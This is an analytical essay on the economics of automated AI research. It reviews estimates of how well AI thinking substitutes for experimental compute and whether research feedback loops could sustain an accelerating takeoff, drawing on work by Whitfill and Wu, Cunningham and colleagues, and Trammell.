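The ratio of one third came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later examined the same figures, which list $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. OpenAI's definitions of the two categories are unknown, so Epoch AI combined them and assumed that the research spending covered two years. This gives about $5 billion for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500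 million. The other 90% went to experiments and other development work, including runs for models OpenAI never released.

By this accounting, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on final training runs, rather than a third as much. This difference makes the estimates wrong if the ratio changed over time, but not if it was always nine, because a constant error changes only the constant in the regression.

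No long series exists for the ratio of research compute to training compute, but the available figures vary. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs' share of that spending at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax, so research spending was about 9, 7 and 3 times training spending. The ratios of actual computation are probably lower, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

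The ratio can also change within a company. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. OpenAI's total compute was growing rapidly at the time, so its research compute is unlikely to have fallen in proportion. In the comments on Forethought's note, Davidson guesses that over the previous decade training runs instead grew faster than the compute available for experiments. If he is right, the total-compute estimate is too high and the frontier estimate is probably too low.

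Even with perfect data on compute, it would be hard to tell whether lower prices caused AI companies to buy more of it. They may have bought more because they discovered that larger models work better, and would have done so even if prices had not changed. The regression would count these purchases as a response to cheaper compute. Oberfield and Raval cite a proof that data on inputs, output and prices over time cannot identify σ unless some price changes are unrelated to changes in technology. They can compare thousands of factories facing different local wages. Whitfill and Wu also use local wages in one of their checks, but only for four companies, and both wages and technology changed a great deal over the decade.

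### The estimate of 0.89

One check lowers the total-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one but not statistically distinguishable from it. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to the main one, although an estimate of 0.89 would make compute and researchers weak complements rather than substitutes.

The check accounts for better algorithms, which let researchers learn more from the same amount of computation. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, so the effective price of compute falls much faster than the rental price. The same increase in purchases then looks like a weaker response to a larger price cut.

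However, the check appears to adjust only the price. If better algorithms make each chip more useful, they also increase the effective amount of compute that a company has. With A for algorithmic efficiency, the equation should be

ln(A · K/H) = σ · ln(A · w/r) + constant

Assuming steady growth rates gives a rough estimate of the size of this correction. The two published estimates imply that wages rose about 1.7-fold a year relative to the price of compute, and that compute per employee rose about fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency rose 2.8-fold a year. After adjusting for this efficiency gain, effective compute per employee rose about 11.6-fold a year and its price relative to wages fell about 4.9-fold, which gives a σ of about 1.5. The 0.89 estimate is therefore weak evidence that compute and labor are complements.

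The exact value would also matter less in this case, because experiments would become more productive along with AI labor. The adjustment makes no difference for frontier experiments, because A cancels out of the ratio of research compute to training compute.

Whitfill and Wu have since written a paper with Cunningham and others in which they call their own findings inconclusive. Their estimates are compatible with almost any view of the bottleneck. The most useful result may be that the answer depends heavily on whether researchers can learn from small experiments.

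### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistical analysis of existing data will not settle the dispute, and propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much progress each group makes. Because a group's budget would not depend on how promising its ideas are, the experiment could isolate the effect of compute on progress.

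Such a trial could test extreme ratios of thinking to compute without a huge number of researchers. In the CES function, the productivity of each unit of compute depends only on the ratio of the two inputs. A group with a hundredth of its normal compute has the same ratio as a company with a hundred times its normal thinking. The table shows how much research the group would still produce, assuming equal weights.

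| σ | Research with a tenth of the compute | Research with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 30% |

A modest trial could detect these differences, but not the effects of doubling the number of researchers. The trial would have to last long enough for people to find more efficient methods, or it would measure only the short-run elasticity. It would also need a measure of progress that gives fair weight to small and large discoveries.

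Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a company can test most ideas in small runs, and compute is less of a bottleneck. Testing this at the largest scale would require enough chips to train a frontier model, which few organizations have.

Ho and Whitfill also propose training models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to measure how much recent progress came from each. If most of it came from better data, they would consider an explosion less likely, though they note that AI might also learn to produce better data. They also suggest checking whether past advances came mainly from companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers.

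Gundlach and coauthors later found, in work cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that algorithmic efficiency in the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over five years, these rates compound to roughly 8-fold and 98-fold. Someone who tested only small models and assumed that the gains stayed the same at larger scales would therefore miss much of the progress. Researchers could still detect it by testing several small sizes and measuring how the gains grow, so the result weakens Davidson's argument about small experiments but does not refute it.

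Jaffe and Sherburn's trial comes closest to an experiment on compute budgets, but it did not test how far additional thinking can replace experiments.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to give teams random amounts of labor and compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labor instead of human labor to make it less so. AI labor would also allow the amount of labor to vary much more widely, since a company can run a hundred copies of an AI researcher far more easily than it can hire a hundred people.

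AI companies may already have data in their own accounts that would help estimate σ. AI researchers and experiments now compete for the same chips, so how a company divides chips between them reflects how well one replaces the other. If AI thinking becomes cheaper and the share of the research budget spent on thinking as a whole grows, σ is probably above one, while if that share shrinks, σ is probably below one.

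OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This may not mean a strong shift toward thinking, because the share may have been tiny at the start and AI was also taking over work from human programmers. Interpreting the growth would require figures for OpenAI's spending on staff, AI labor and experiments over the same months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any AI company spends on running AI for research.

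## Models without a single constant elasticity

Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates, and most arguments about them, assume that AI research has one elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments (σ), which better data would reveal. The assumption comes from the CES function, which gives σ the same value whether a company has ten or ten million researchers for every test run.

In real research, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, σ, may not be constant. Suppose one in a hundred of a company's test runs leads to an improvement. More thought about which tests to run could raise that to one in ten, and then to one in two. Thinking replaces experiments very well here, because the company gets 50 times as many improvements from the same number of runs. But the success rate can't go above 100%, so eventually the company needs more runs or a larger improvement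 from each one. In this case, σ would start high and fall as the success rate neared its limit. σ could also rise over time if AIs that are short of chips invent research methods that need fewer of them.

Past data may not help much. A reader who commented on Forethought's note estimated that compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold in 13 years. A takeoff would lower this ratio. A 10,000-fold rise in thinking with compute fixed would return it to its level at the start of that period, but models were far smaller then and a test run took far less compute.

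In an online discussion of the estimates, Whitfill agreed that σ might not be constant and described a takeoff that accelerates for a while and then fizzles when σ falls below one.

### An elasticity that falls during takeoff

Growth accelerates while thinking's share of research cost exceeds (1 − φ)/λ, the threshold derived earlier. As AI labor grows, that share rises when σ is above one and falls when σ is below one.

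This example uses the same values as the earlier worked example (φ = 0.7, λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.3 on experiments and a threshold of 0.5), except that σ is 2 until AI labor has grown 100-fold and 0.5 from then on. The table gives growth rates as multiples of the starting rate.

| Growth in AI labor | σ always 2 | σ falls from 2 to 0.5 | σ always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
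| 100-fold | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.51 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.26 |
| 10,000-fold | 10 | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 million-fold | 41 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

Growth keeps accelerating for some time after σ falls. When σ falls, thinking accounts for 96% of research cost, and AI labor has to grow another 23-fold before that share drops to the 50% threshold. Growth peaks at 4.8 times its starting rate, when AI labor has grown about 2,300-fold.

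If AI labor doubles every three months at the start, σ falls after about 13 months. Growth peaks after 17 months and returns to its starting rate after about 30. By then, AI labor has grown 1.7 million-fold. If σ had stayed at 2, technology would have become infinite after about 19 months.

An economist with perfect data from the first 13 months would estimate σ = 2 and predict a singularity. The forecast would be nearly right for a few months, with the next 23-fold rise in AI labor taking 3.6 months rather than the predicted 3.3, but it would be badly wrong after that.

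### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask only whether feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration now. They draw AI research as a diagram in which each arrow is an output elasticity. They multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop, add up the loops and compare the total with one. In the main loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. After some rearranging, its strength is the product of three numbers:

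- the return to research, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit of growth in logarithmic terms, or 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency

The second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, hence the 15% threshold reported earlier. At exactly that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points. This doubles research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last.

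Their estimate of 9% per point since coding agents appeared gives a total of about 0.6. They expect the figure to rise because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the 9% is based on staff's reports of their own productivity, and labor is only one input to research, so the true total was probably lower. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

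The elasticity of substitution affects the product indirectly, by determining how fast the second number falls as experiments become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest calculating that number by multiplying AI labor's share of research spending by the gain in effective AI labor from one more index point, which they put at roughly 15% to 30%.

Suppose a fully automated company spends 60% of its research budget on AI researchers and 40% on experiments. With the upper figure of 30%, the loop's strength is 1 × (0.3 × 0.6) × 6.5 = 1.17 at any σ. The next table shows what happens after AI labor grows tenfold while experiments stay constant.

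| σ | AI labor's share of cost | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.25 |
| 0.83 | 49% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.61 |

The loop drops below one when AI labor has grown only 1.4-fold if σ = 0.5, and about 6-fold if σ = 0.83. Measuring the loop today would give the same result in all four cases.

### Growth spurts from other causes

The loop can weaken even when thinking and experiments are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce "growth spurts." Suppose training consists of two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts total compute use by a little less than half, and further improvements to it save very little more. This is a CES function with σ = 0.5, but it combines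 the two training processes rather than thinking and experiments.

Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed.

Training compute may impose another limit. Gundlach and coauthors found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case, in which the amount of training compute caps capabilities however good the algorithms become. With a fixed stock of chips, capabilities would eventually stop rising. The best objection, which Cunningham and colleagues also give, is that companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. A company that expected no more chips would look for different algorithms.

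Some direct evidence suggests that extra AI thinking runs into diminishing returns quickly. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had worked on the problem estimated that human labor cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up. The agents' first gains cost much less, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This is weak evidence about σ because it comes from a single run on one heavily studied problem, and the cost included chips for experiments as well as for thinking.

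### Better experiments as a second channel

In the calibration, a more capable AI helps only by doing more research work with the same inference compute. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of choosing better experiments. Since December 2025, the compute that a model saves on their benchmark by choosing better experiments has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is equivalent to about 15% more experimental compute per point.

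The new channel could decide whether the loop sustains itself. If a fully automated company spends two thirds of its research budget on experiments and a third on AI researchers, the loop's strength is 0.33 to 0.65 without the channel and 0.98 to 1.3 with it. Human staff weaken this result considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if people still take a third of research spending, the loop cannot sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30%.

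The channel also makes σ less important. If each index point adds 15% to effective experiments and 15% to 30% to effective AI labor, experiments grow at least half as fast as thinking, and the ratio between them changes slowly.

However, the 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 index points, and at 8.8 the loop in the example stays below one throughout the range. Before December 2025, the doubling took 15.7 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the eight problems, the compute savings of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to establish the drop statistically. The savings fell by similar proportions for the older and newer models, so this result gives no reason to think that progress is slower on messier problems.

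### Measuring the strength of the loop

The answers to Cunningham and colleagues' manager survey hardly depend on σ, so the survey is a poor way to estimate σ but a good way to estimate thinking's share. If parallel work is not duplicated and σ is between 0.5 and 2, doubling the number of researchers should raise progress by 20% to 30% when thinking's share is one third, by 33% to 46% when it is one half, and by 54% to 66% when it is 70%. These ranges do not overlap. Answers to the question about doubling both inputs would show how much work is duplicated, since progress would double if none were and rise by only about 50% at λ = 0.6.

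A company that repeated the survey every few months could also infer σ from how thinking's share changed as AI labor grew. Cunningham and colleagues also propose giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, which would test σ more directly.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure has a more definite meaning in this framework. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. If it had reached 10% by July and compute took two thirds of the research budget, AI labor's share of spending would be about 7%, and the loop's strength would be at most 0.13.

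That is far below the 0.6 implied by what Anthropic staff report. To reach 0.6, a company would have to spend about 30% of its research budget on running AI researchers. Staff may overstate how much AI helps them, or companies may get much more from AI than they pay for it, in which case spending shares are a poor guide to the loop. But the 10% is only an illustration, and the two companies may differ. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending, how fast their algorithms improve, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

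### Research that cannot all happen at once

The usual idea production function puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, it implies that a company could make progress 1,000 times faster, even within a single afternoon, by increasing research effort 100,000-fold. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds.

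Trammell proposes that effective research input equals either raw input, such as researchers and chips, or "parallelization technology," whichever is smaller. Parallelization technology is whatever lets people or AIs divide research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example, and an accurate simulator of the factory would be another.

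This is the left-shoe, right-shoe case of perfect complements (σ = 0), but the scarce shoe can become more plentiful. What matters is how fast. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the conventional conclusions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
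- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version without experiments shows how the cases differ. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, and the number that can usefully work at once grows in proportion to A^π. If π is below one, the condition for a singularity is φ + πλ > 1. Replacing π with χ gives the condition for experiments that become more productive at a rate χ. The table uses φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.6 and assumes the limit on parallel work applies from the start.

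| π | Growth rate after A has grown 100-fold | After 10,000-fold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.0 | 16 | Explosion at the conventional speed |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Slower explosion |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Growth fades |

Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, because new copies need no training and can share code, notes and results immediately. If a company could at first use 100 times as many AI researchers as it had, the limit at π = 0.5 would not apply until their number had grown 10,000-fold. Growth would by then be 16 times its starting rate and would stay there.

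Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Experiments have their own limit, which Trammell calls serial depth. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. A company could not avoid the wait by testing everything at once, because there are far too many possible models.

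Better thinking could still reduce the number of experiments that must happen in sequence. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark measures this, since each researcher had one chip and ran one experiment at a time. A compute multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same result in less than half the running time on the same hardware. Better thinking may therefore reduce some of the waiting, even though extra chips cannot.

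Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion, but says that the usual evidence cannot show whether or when it will happen. He believes that companies in the past mostly ran short of researchers and equipment before they ran out of ways to use them together. If so, historical growth rates contain almost no information about π. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, for a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before they begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

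### Automated research at constant compute

Another model drops the CES function and multiplies the inputs instead. It describes AI research after AI has replaced the researchers and the stock of chips has stopped growing. In the notation used for the other models, it is

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · (A^χ · K)^a · (A^η · L)^b

K is the physical compute for experiments and L is the physical compute that runs AI researchers. Better algorithms raise the effective amount of the first at a rate χ and of the second at a rate η. The exponents a and b give the effect of each input on the speed of progress. Since K and L are constant, everything reduces to a single power of A, and growth explodes if

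φ + aχ + bη > 1

The argument for this model is that an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas keep making the same inputs more productive, while a CES function describes how much research a company gets from its inputs at one moment. On this view, the dispute over ρ concerns the wrong question, since even a reliable estimate of ρ = −0.4 would not rule out an explosion. The unstable estimates of ρ are then a reason to look at other numbers, most importantly η, because no earlier technology has improved its own researchers.

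The argument works well against anyone who calculates a limit from a CES function alone. It doesn't apply to Whitfill and Wu, who put the CES function inside an idea production function. It also doesn't remove the elasticity of substitution, because multiplying powers of K and L gives a Cobb–Douglas function, so the model has an implicit σ of one.

That choice can decide the result. If experiments have weight γ, then a = γλ and b = (1 − γ)λ, so the condition depends on an average of χ and η. It depends only on the smaller of χ and η when σ is below one, and only on the larger when σ is above one.

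Suppose φ = 0.7, λ = 0.6, η = 1 and χ = 0.4, with a weight of two thirds on experiments. The left-hand side is 1.06 at σ = 1, which means an explosion. It is 0.94 if σ is below one and 1.3 if above. The left-hand side is independent of σ only if better algorithms help experiments and AI researchers equally.

### What each approach needs to have measured

| Approach | What someone must measure | Evidence so far |
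|---|---|---|
| CES function with a fixed σ | σ, γ, φ and λ | Conflicting estimates of σ from four companies |
| σ that changes | σ at ratios no company has reached | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The strength of each link in the loop now | Rough figures for two links, almost none for the effect of capabilities on research effort |
| Trammell | How fast the ability to use many researchers at once improves | Almost none |
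| Constant compute | How much better algorithms help AI researchers and experiments, and how much each input matters | Rough estimates of algorithmic progress, not separated by use |

Cunningham and colleagues need the fewest assumptions, since a company could measure every link at today's ratio of thinking to experiments, but their test covers only the present. Tadepalli instead derives the elasticities from a model of research tasks, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. The main uncertainty in that model is the rate of efficiency progress, which AI companies could also measure.

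Trammell's π and the constant-compute model's χ and η are harder to measure because they describe how fast something improves, which takes more than one observation to estimate. But researchers could begin to estimate them before a takeoff by running experiments with AI agents. A changing σ is the hardest to deal with because, although trials with very small compute budgets could reach extreme ratios today, they would use today's research methods.

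Repeated measurements of the loop could still give some warning of a slowdown. In the example where σ falls from 2 to 0.5, experiments' share of the research budget drops to 4% and then starts to rise about three and a half months before growth peaks. A company that checked its spending every month could notice this rise in time, if it had been dividing its budget efficiently.
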